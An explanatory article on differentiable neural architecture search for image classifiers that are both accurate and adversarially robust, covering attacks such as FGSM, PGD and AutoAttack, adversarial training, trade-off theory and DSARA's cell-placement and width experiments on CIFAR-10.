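# Neural architecture search for networks that are both accurate and adversarially robust

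## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and differentiable architecture search

Neural architecture search automates the design of a neural network's structure, or architecture: which operations the network applies to its input, how those operations connect, and how wide each layer is. Usually a person chooses the architecture before training, and training adjusts only the weights, the numbers inside the operations. This becomes a problem for image classifiers when someone deliberately alters images to cause mistakes. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the network on such altered images, but it also adjusts only the weights. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (Ou, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the search method DSARA, is motivated by the fact that a network with a poor architecture can perform badly on both ordinary and altered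 images even after adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) had made a stronger claim, that the lowest achievable loss for a given set of permitted alterations depends entirely on the architecture. With the data held constant, that is close to true by definition. Evidence is needed to show how much architectures differ and whether a search can find one that does well on both kinds of image.

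### Adversarial examples and how to find them

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Let $g_k(x)$ be the score that a network gives to class $k$ for an image $x$, and suppose the network correctly assigns $x$ to class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

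The second condition limits the change in any pixel value to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Other distance measures are possible, but robust architecture search mostly uses this one.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The usual budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by at most 8. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack at a stated budget.

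Changes this small can cause errors because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker moves each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes move the score in the same direction, by a total of $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. On a CIFAR-10 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 per input moves the score by about $96m$. Random noise of the same size moves it far less because the effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

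The attack they built on this idea is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes the loss $L$, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and computes its gradient with respect to the image instead of the weights. Then it moves each pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\omega, x, y)\big),$$

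where $\omega$ stands for the network weights and $y$ for the correct label. With $\varepsilon$ at a quarter of the pixel range, this single step made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images.

One long step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\omega, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

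Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ clips every pixel value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues start it from a random point inside the budget, and on CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2/255. Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps (PGD-20). Because the same network's accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named.

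### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

FGSM and PGD need useful gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking makes the gradients unhelpful, so these attacks fail and the network looks robust, but a better attack can still find adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masking. Using attacks designed to get around it, they broke six of these defences completely and one partially.

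Masking can also arise by accident. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 doesn't change its decisions, but the probability of the correct class may then round to exactly 1. If it does, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, becomes zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with nearly this defect. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under a set of four different attacks.

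That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work without tuning for each new defence. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. They begin with large steps, and if progress has stalled at a fixed checkpoint, they halve the step and return to the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other maximises a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same factor, so the problem just described does not affect it. The other two attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image. A test image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

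Even then, the result is an upper limit, because failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists, but it is a much tighter limit than most papers had been giving. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Mądry and colleagues had conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They were about right for their own kind of network, whose robust accuracy fell by 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several defences that had reported higher robustness scored lower than this network under AutoAttack.

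AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to detect and that its results are sensitive to image resolution. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats a more general concern that a failed attack can look like real robustness when the test uses one fixed budget. For ranking architectures on the same small images, these faults probably matter less than having every group run the same attacks with the same settings.

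### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training places an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\omega, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which seeks the change $\delta$ to each image, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss small. Mądry and colleagues solve the problem approximately, one batch of images at a time. They fix the weights, run PGD on every image in the batch, and then take a gradient step on the weights using the attacked images instead of the originals. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass,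 so training against 7-step PGD takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem guarantees that such a weight update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM losses, which reduced their digit classifier's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the perturbation budget is large, a network trained against FGSM can fit the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD gives resistance to PGD and a range of other attacks,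 but it lowers accuracy on clean images. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

The result of adversarial training also depends on the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks gave every image the same class, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. As they enlarged the networks, the loss on attacked images fell. This is direct evidence that an architecture can limit what adversarial training achieves, but it concerns size and doesn't show what the choice and arrangement of operations, which a search can explore, contribute.

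### Cells and candidate operations

Early search methods more or less trained many architectures and kept the best, guided by reinforcement learning or simulated evolution. The best-known results took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) reduced this to four GPU days or less with differentiable architecture search, introduced in *DARTS*. Their method represents the choice among architectures as continuous numbers that gradient descent can adjust along with the weights. *HERCULES* (2026) notes that several robust search methods extend DARTS, including AdvRush, RNAS and RACL. DSARA also builds on it.

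DARTS does not design a whole network. It designs a cell, a small block of operations, and builds the network by stacking copies. A cell is a directed graph with seven nodes. Each node holds a feature map, a stack of grids of numbers computed from the image, and each grid is one channel. Two input nodes take the outputs of the two preceding cells. Four intermediate nodes come next, in a fixed order, and each receives an edge from every input node and every earlier intermediate node. An operation $o^{(i,j)}$ on the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ transforms the feature map on its way, and node $j$ adds up what arrives:

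$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}\big(x^{(i)}\big).$$

The output node concatenates the four intermediate feature maps. The intermediate nodes have 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14 incoming edges in total, and designing the cell means choosing an operation for each edge.

For images, DARTS offers eight candidates per edge. Four are convolutions: separable convolutions with 3×3 and 5×5 windows, and a dilated version of each. An ordinary convolution slides a window over the feature map and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of everything in the window across all channels. A separable convolution first filters each channel on its own, then mixes the channels at each position. For a 3×3 window with 16 channels in and out, this takes 400 weights instead of 2,304. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the positions it reads, so nine weights can cover a 5×5 area.

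The other four candidates have no weights in their basic form. Max pooling replaces each value with the largest in its 3×3 neighbourhood, and average pooling replaces it with the mean. A skip connection, or identity, passes the feature map on unchanged. The zero operation outputs only zeros, which is equivalent to having no edge.

A network contains normal cells, which keep the height and width of the feature map, and reduction cells, which halve them and sit one third and two thirds of the way through the network. All normal cells share one design and all reduction cells share another. The search space, the set of architectures the search can return, still contains about $10^{18}$ combinations of the two designs.

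### From a choice to a mixture

Gradient descent cannot switch an edge from pooling to convolution, because there is nothing in between to move through. DARTS creates the in-between. During the search every edge applies all its candidate operations at once and outputs a weighted average of their results:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x).$$

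The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The architecture parameters $\alpha$, one for each candidate on each edge, are separate from the weights $\omega$ inside the operations. The network that contains all the candidates is the supernet. Other papers, such as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), call it the one-shot or weight-sharing model because all the architectures inside it use the same weights.

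Take one edge with only three candidates and some invented values of $\alpha$:

| Operation | α | exp(α) | Share in the supernet | Share after discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 separable convolution | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Skip connection | 0.7 | 2.01 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Max pooling | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the supernet, the edge outputs the sum of 0.52 times the result of the convolution, 0.31 times the unchanged input (the skip connection) and 0.17 times the pooled input. Gradient descent raises the skip connection's $\alpha$ if giving it a larger share would lower the loss, and the other shares then shrink. At the end of the search, the edge keeps only the convolution and loses the two operations that supplied 48% of the mixture. If the skip connection's $\alpha$ had ended at 1.3, its share would have been 45% against 41% for the convolution, and the finished network would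 have had a skip connection on this edge instead.

### The two-level problem

DARTS divides the training images into two halves and fits $\omega$ on one and $\alpha$ on the other:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L_{\text{train}}(\omega, \alpha).$$

The lower level trains the weights for a given architecture on the training half. The upper level searches for the architecture whose trained weights do best on the validation half, which is not used to train the weights. Liu and colleagues also tried fitting $\alpha$ and $\omega$ jointly on all the data, without the split. The resulting cells had test errors of 4.16% or 3.56% on CIFAR-10, depending on the variant, against 2.76% for the full method. Both were worse than the 3.29% they got by sampling 24 architectures at random and keeping the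 best. They hypothesize that the architecture parameters overfit when they are fitted to the same images as the weights.

Solving the problem exactly would mean training the weights to the end after every small change to $\alpha$. DARTS instead alternates two steps:

1. Update $\alpha$ with the gradient of the validation loss, $\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(\omega - \xi \nabla_\omega L_{\text{train}}(\omega,\alpha),\, \alpha\big)$.
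2. Update $\omega$ with the gradient of the training loss, $\nabla_\omega L_{\text{train}}(\omega,\alpha)$.

The expression inside the first gradient approximates the fully trained weights by taking a single training step of size $\xi$ from the current ones, so the update to $\alpha$ partly accounts for how the weights would respond. Setting $\xi$ to zero removes this step and treats the current weights as if they were already optimal. This first-order version takes 1.5 GPU days instead of 4, and its cells had an error of 3.00% on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that the alternation converges, but in practice it settled with a suitable $\xi$.

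### Discretisation and retraining

When the search ends, each edge of the supernet still mixes several operations. Discretisation turns the supernet into one ordinary network by keeping the operation with the largest share on each edge. DARTS also removes edges, leaving each intermediate node with the two incoming edges whose best operations have the largest shares. If the best operations on a node's three incoming edges had shares of 0.61, 0.52 and 0.40, DARTS would remove the edge with 0.40. DARTS excludes the zero operation from these comparisons because its share is a poor indicator of whether an edge is useful. A larger share for it only scales down what reaches the node, and the normalisation layers undo that scaling.

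Liu and colleagues then discard the weights from the search, stack the new cells into a larger network and train it from scratch on all the training images. The search uses a stack of only 8 cells so that the supernet, which has to hold every candidate in memory, fits on one graphics processor. The final network has 20 cells, with more channels in each. They run the search four times from different random starts and pick the cell that does best on validation images after a short training run.

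The search thus optimises the cell in a different form in the supernet from the one it takes in the final network, and this mismatch is one source of DARTS's well-known failures. DARTS also had a modest advantage over random sampling, reducing error by about half a percentage point. Liu and colleagues took the strong performance of random sampling as a sign of how much the design of the search space matters.

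Robust search usually keeps the 8-cell search network, the 20-cell final network and the even split of the CIFAR-10 training images. Its first addition is adversarial training of the final network. Ou and colleagues train theirs for 200 epochs (passes through the data) against 7-step PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, and test it against attacks with the same $\varepsilon$.

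## Why accuracy and robustness conflict, and what it means for both limits to rise

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget, ε, grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same CIFAR-10 network against several budgets. Its clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training, 89.6% after training against ε = 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. Mixing clean images into each training batch at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

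A better architecture might avoid some of this loss if it comes from the networks and the training methods. But if the images themselves make the loss unavoidable, an architecture search can only select how much accuracy to give up.

### A problem where no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the loss can be unavoidable, using an artificial problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example has one reliable feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each following a normal distribution with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\mu$ is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, but the average of many is very useful. With $d$ = 10,000 and $\mu$ = 0.03, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99.8% of the time,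 compared with 95% for the reliable feature if $p$ = 0.95.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $2\mu$, here 0.06. This is far too little to flip the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. But subtracting $2\mu y$ from each weak feature changes its mean from $\mu y$ to $-\mu y$, its mean in the other class. A classifier that averages the weak features is then almost always wrong.

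The theorem covers every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the budget is at least $2\mu$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p$ = 0.95 and $\delta$ = 0.01, the limit is 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all examples, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, which means following the weak features over the reliable one. In the other 95%, the reliable feature is right. If an attacker reverses the weak features of one of these examples, it looks exactly like a clean example from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier follows the weak features at least four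 times in five, and now gets the example wrong. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the 95% correctly under attack, which is 19% of all examples. The remaining 5% don't raise this limit, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong class. A classifier could get them right only by making errors on ordinary clean examples, which are far more common.

More training data would not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, which is the highest robust accuracy possible in this problem.

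*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a related effect in a simple model of adversarial training. The useful signal in the model's hard examples is weaker than the attack budget, so an attacker can reverse the signal. Training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

### Natural error and boundary error

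Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across and change its answer. The robust error is the sum of the two, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. This does not imply that accuracy and robustness conflict, because both errors could be zero.

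Accuracy and robustness conflict when reducing the error on clean inputs increases the error under attack, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into stretches of length ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows every stretch makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because every point is within ε of a boundary. If a classifier always gives the same answer, an attacker cannot change it, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 50%.

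Their training method, TRADES, gives each error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's output. The term with the label $y$ rewards correct answers on clean images. The other term penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The weight $\beta$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the original) sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard hand-designed network with 18 layers, and tested against PGD-20 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255:

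| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Right on the clean image, wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

From the top row to the bottom row, natural error rises by about 10 percentage points and boundary error falls by about 34. This is strong evidence of a trade-off for one architecture under one training method, but it doesn't show whether the same trade-off is unavoidable for every architecture.

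### Whether real images force the conflict

Both artificial examples depend on classes that overlap or nearly touch. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether classes of real images are also this close. For each training image they found the nearest training image of a different class, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 steps out of 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of a different class was 0.220. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel value by at most 8 steps, so two images of different classes would stay far apart even if both were moved towards each other. The other three datasets gave similar results, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images.

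If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier exists for any budget up to $r$. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. An attack of size $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the correct class remains at least as close as any other. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off on image datasets is not inherent. In their view, the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to these datasets because it assumes overlapping normal distributions and a budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

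The result shows that an accurate and robust classifier for these images can exist, but not whether a network can learn one from the available data. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of every class, while a real network has 50,000 examples. The distances were also measured only between images in the datasets, and two photographs can easily differ by 54 steps in at least one of 3,072 values.

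The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is the harder part. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. Robust accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES at $\beta$ = 6, dropout raised clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7% and robust accuracy under 10-step PGD from 48.6% to 52.3%. With ordinary adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but slightly lowered robust accuracy. They argued that most parts of the training process, including architectures, were still designed for clean accuracy, and suggested architecture search as one way forward.

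In newer theory, the conflict arises in learning itself. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares learning methods by how quickly their worst-case error falls as the number of examples grows. For a certain range of attack budgets, no method can reduce both ordinary error and error under attack at the fastest possible rate for each. This result covers the worst case over a broad family of distributions, and photographs may well be easier.

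### How capacity gives architecture a role

The conflict may also arise because the classifier is too simple. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed problems in which simple classifiers face a trade-off and more complex ones don't. In one, each of $n$ inputs equals the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.5. The simple classifiers are linear and output the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs.

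Using more inputs makes a linear classifier more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to attack. With $n$ = 100,000, the sum of all the inputs averages $2{,}000y$ with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always correct on clean data. However, the attacker can shift the sum by 50,000. A classifier that reads only one input is safe from the attack, because a change of 0.5 cannot flip +1 to −1, but it's right only 51% of the time.

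The trade-off disappears if the classifier first rounds each input to the nearer of +1 and −1. Rounding undoes every change the attacker can make, so the sum is as accurate under attack as on clean data. A linear classifier cannot do this with any choice of weights, because rounding is nonlinear. Real images have no such simple fix, but the example shows that a trade-off can come from the set of architectures considered and disappear when that set grows. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) supports this view for rich sets of classifiers. It measures geometric accuracy by how closely the regions a classifier assigns to each class match the ideal ones, and finds that robust classifiers lose at most an amount of order √ε or ε, which vanishes as the attack budget ε shrinks.

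Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connected robustness to the number of parameters. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most by which a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small constant means that small changes to an image have small effects. Suppose a function with $N$ parameters fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ more closely than the noise in their labels should allow. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, its Lipschitz constant must then be at least

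$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}} .$$

The proof is a counting argument. The chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $\ell$ fits all $n$ noisy labels is at most about $e^{-nd/\ell^2}$. A family with $N$ parameters contains roughly $e^{N}$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, $N$ has to be at least about $nd/\ell^2$, which rearranges to the formula. Fitting the data smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, compared with about $n$ to fit it at all.

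For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The networks from other robust searches that Ou and colleagues compared with their own have 2 to 6 million parameters. This gap doesn't show that the networks are too small to be robust, because the dimension that matters is probably much lower than the number of pixel values. The law also concerns Euclidean distance and the fit to noisy training labels, whereas robust search limits the change in each pixel and measures accuracy on test images. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with real data highly speculative. It suggests 1 to 10 million parameters for handwritten digits. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on these digits, robust accuracy rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

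Size alone is not enough either. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law under weaker assumptions and cites earlier work on two kinds of model. One never becomes robust, however many parameters it has, while the other meets the bound once it has about $nd$ parameters. So the form of a network can matter as well as its size. Because size still matters, a search might improve robustness just by choosing larger networks, so comparisons between architectures need to account for size.

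### Moving along a front and moving to a better one

Each trained network is a point on a plot of clean accuracy against robust accuracy. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network in the collection dominates. Moving along the front means giving up some of one accuracy to gain some of the other. Adding new networks to the collection can move the front outwards, and a network on the new front can then be better on both measures than one on the old front.

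The TRADES results show both kinds of movement. Raising $\beta$ on ResNet-18 moves the network along a front. When Zhang and colleagues kept $\beta$ at 1 but used WRN-34-10, a much deeper and wider network, clean accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.6% and robust accuracy from 44.7% to 49.1%. The larger network still has a trade-off, since raising $\beta$ to 6 lowered its clean accuracy to 84.9% and raised its robust accuracy to 56.6%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, using a method that trains on many perturbation budgets at once. ResNet-18 had 92.1% clean accuracy and 43.5% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the larger WRN-28-10 had 94.2% and 48.3%.

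Training can also shift the front. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues adapted one pretrained image model to new datasets with seven fine-tuning methods. They tracked clean and robust accuracy during training, using 15-step PGD with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, clean accuracy rose to about 90%, while robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after roughly 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%. They found a trade-off with every method, but some methods had much better fronts than others, and the best method depended on the dataset. Robustness was low overall because they didn't use adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tries to improve both accuracies by changing adversarial training itself. Researchers can therefore credit an improvement to the architecture only if they keep the training method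 fixed.

So far, better architectures and training methods have not eliminated the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares published robust models with ordinary ones. On the ImageNet photograph dataset, robust models tested with a budget of 4/255 had clean accuracies between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.6% for the best ordinary models. The gap was still substantial between robust and ordinary versions of the same architecture.

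### The two upper bounds of a search space

Let $S$ be a search space, and fix the training recipe, including the attack, the budget and the number of epochs. Let $C(a)$ and $R(a)$ be the clean and robust accuracy that architecture $a$ reaches after this training. The two upper bounds of the space are

$$U_{\text{clean}}(S) = \max_{a \in S} C(a), \qquad U_{\text{rob}}(S) = \max_{a \in S} R(a).$$

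Enlarging the space cannot lower either bound. If $S'$ contains every architecture in $S$ and some new ones, the network that had the highest clean accuracy in $S$ is still available in $S'$, and so is the one that had the highest robust accuracy. The new architectures can only match or beat them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $S$ contains networks A, B and C, and $S'$ adds D and E:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the front of S | On the front of S′ |
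|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 49% | yes | no |
| B | 84% | 52% | yes | no |
| C | 83% | 50% | no | no |
| D | 86% | 54% | not in S | yes |
| E | 88% | 51% | not in S | yes |

The upper bound on clean accuracy rises from 87% to 88%, and the upper bound on robust accuracy rises from 52% to 54%. No network reaches both new bounds, because one comes from E and the other from D. Both bounds can therefore rise even though choosing between D and E still means giving up some of one kind of accuracy for the other.

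Both limits can rise even if the conflict is inherent in the data. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the upper bound over all possible classifiers is close to 100% for clean accuracy and 95% for robust accuracy, but no classifier reaches both. The bounds for a limited search space could be well below these values, and enlarging the space could then raise both. The search for better architectures therefore doesn't have to wait until theorists agree on whether the conflict is inherent. A positive correlation between the two accuracies across a whole search space would not settle this question, because the many weaker networks can produce the correlation while the few best ones still face a trade-off.

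The enlargement argument applies only if the new search space contains the old one, so it fails when a designer replaces some architectures with others. DSARA's search space, for example, allows different cells near the input and the output, which alone would enlarge the space, but it also changes the widths, which removes the original networks.

The argument also concerns only what the space contains, and a search may find neither of the networks that set the bounds. A larger space is often harder to search, so the search can return a worse network even though the bounds have not fallen. A better network does not show that a bound has risen either, since the search may only have come closer to the existing bound. The accuracy of the best network found usually underestimates the bound, although chance can make it an overestimate. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard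 error of half a percentage point, and picking the best of several networks favours those that scored well by chance.

Ou and colleagues report that their search space raises the upper bounds of both accuracy and robustness. They note that the networks they compare come from different search spaces and lie on "different Pareto Fronts", so the results do not imply that accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. They compare one network from each version of the space. If one of these networks is both more accurate and more robust than another, the worse one cannot be on the Pareto front of the combined spaces. But a single network per space can't show the shape of a front or how far the search was from either upper bound.

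## The search space: which cells go where and how wide they are

Unlike the usual search space, DSARA's allows the last part of the network to have a different cell from the rest, and makes that part narrower than usual. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) keeps both changes in ARNAS, a closely related method.

### One normal cell for the whole network

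Two reduction cells divide a DARTS network into three stages. A 20-cell network has six normal cells in each stage, and all 18 share one design. On CIFAR-10, the feature maps measure 32×32 in the first stage, 16×16 in the second and 8×8 in the third.

The width of a stage is its number of channels. By convention it doubles at each reduction cell, a pattern written as 1-2-4. The final DARTS network for CIFAR-10 has widths of 36, 72 and 144. Doubling keeps the computation roughly equal across stages. The computation needed to mix channels at one position grows with the square of the width, so it quadruples, but the reduction cell leaves a quarter as many positions.

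This layout comes from searches for ordinary training, and *NERO-Net* (2026) finds that a significant portion of robust architecture search still relies on such cell-based spaces. The layout excludes any network that uses one kind of normal cell near the input and another near the output. Ou and colleagues suspected that such networks might suit adversarial training. They took the idea from *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which had found that depth and width affect robustness differently in different stages.

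### Two normal cells and a narrower last stage

DSARA and ARNAS search for two normal cells. The "Accurate Cell" (A) fills the first two stages and the "Robust Cell" (R) fills the third, so the arrangement is A-A-R. Despite their names, the cells differ only in position, because they have the same candidate operations and the search optimises both for the same losses.

Swapping the letters therefore doesn't change the search space, so R-R-A is the same as A-A-R. With two cell designs for three stages, two stages must share a design, and the stage with its own cell can be the last (A-A-R), the first (R-A-A) or the middle one (A-R-A). Testing placement means testing which two stages should share a cell.

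DARTS has about $10^9$ possible designs per cell, so adding a third cell design to its two raises the number of combinations from about $10^{18}$ to $10^{27}$. Ou and colleagues did not test giving each stage its own normal cell, which would raise the number to about $10^{36}$. At the same widths, that space would contain all three arrangements, so both of its upper bounds would be at least as high as theirs.

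The second change is to the width, which doubles at the first reduction cell but stays the same at the second. This 1-2-2 pattern gives the final network widths of 64, 128 and 128.

### Tests of placement and width

Ou and colleagues searched under six settings and adversarially trained the resulting networks on CIFAR-10:

| Normal cells by stage | Relative widths | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
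|---|---|---|---|
| A-A-R | 1-2-2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| R-A-A | 1-2-2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| A-R-A | 1-2-2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |
| A-A-R | 1-2-3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| A-A-R | 1-2-4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| A-A-A | 1-2-4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |

The first three rows are the best evidence that placement matters, because they have the same width pattern. A-A-R beats R-A-A by 4.2 points on clean images and 3.4 under attack, and it beats A-R-A by more. But each row is a single network, with no measure of how much results vary between searches. The network in the first row is also the best that the method found, and Ou and colleagues don't state how many searches they ran for the other rows.

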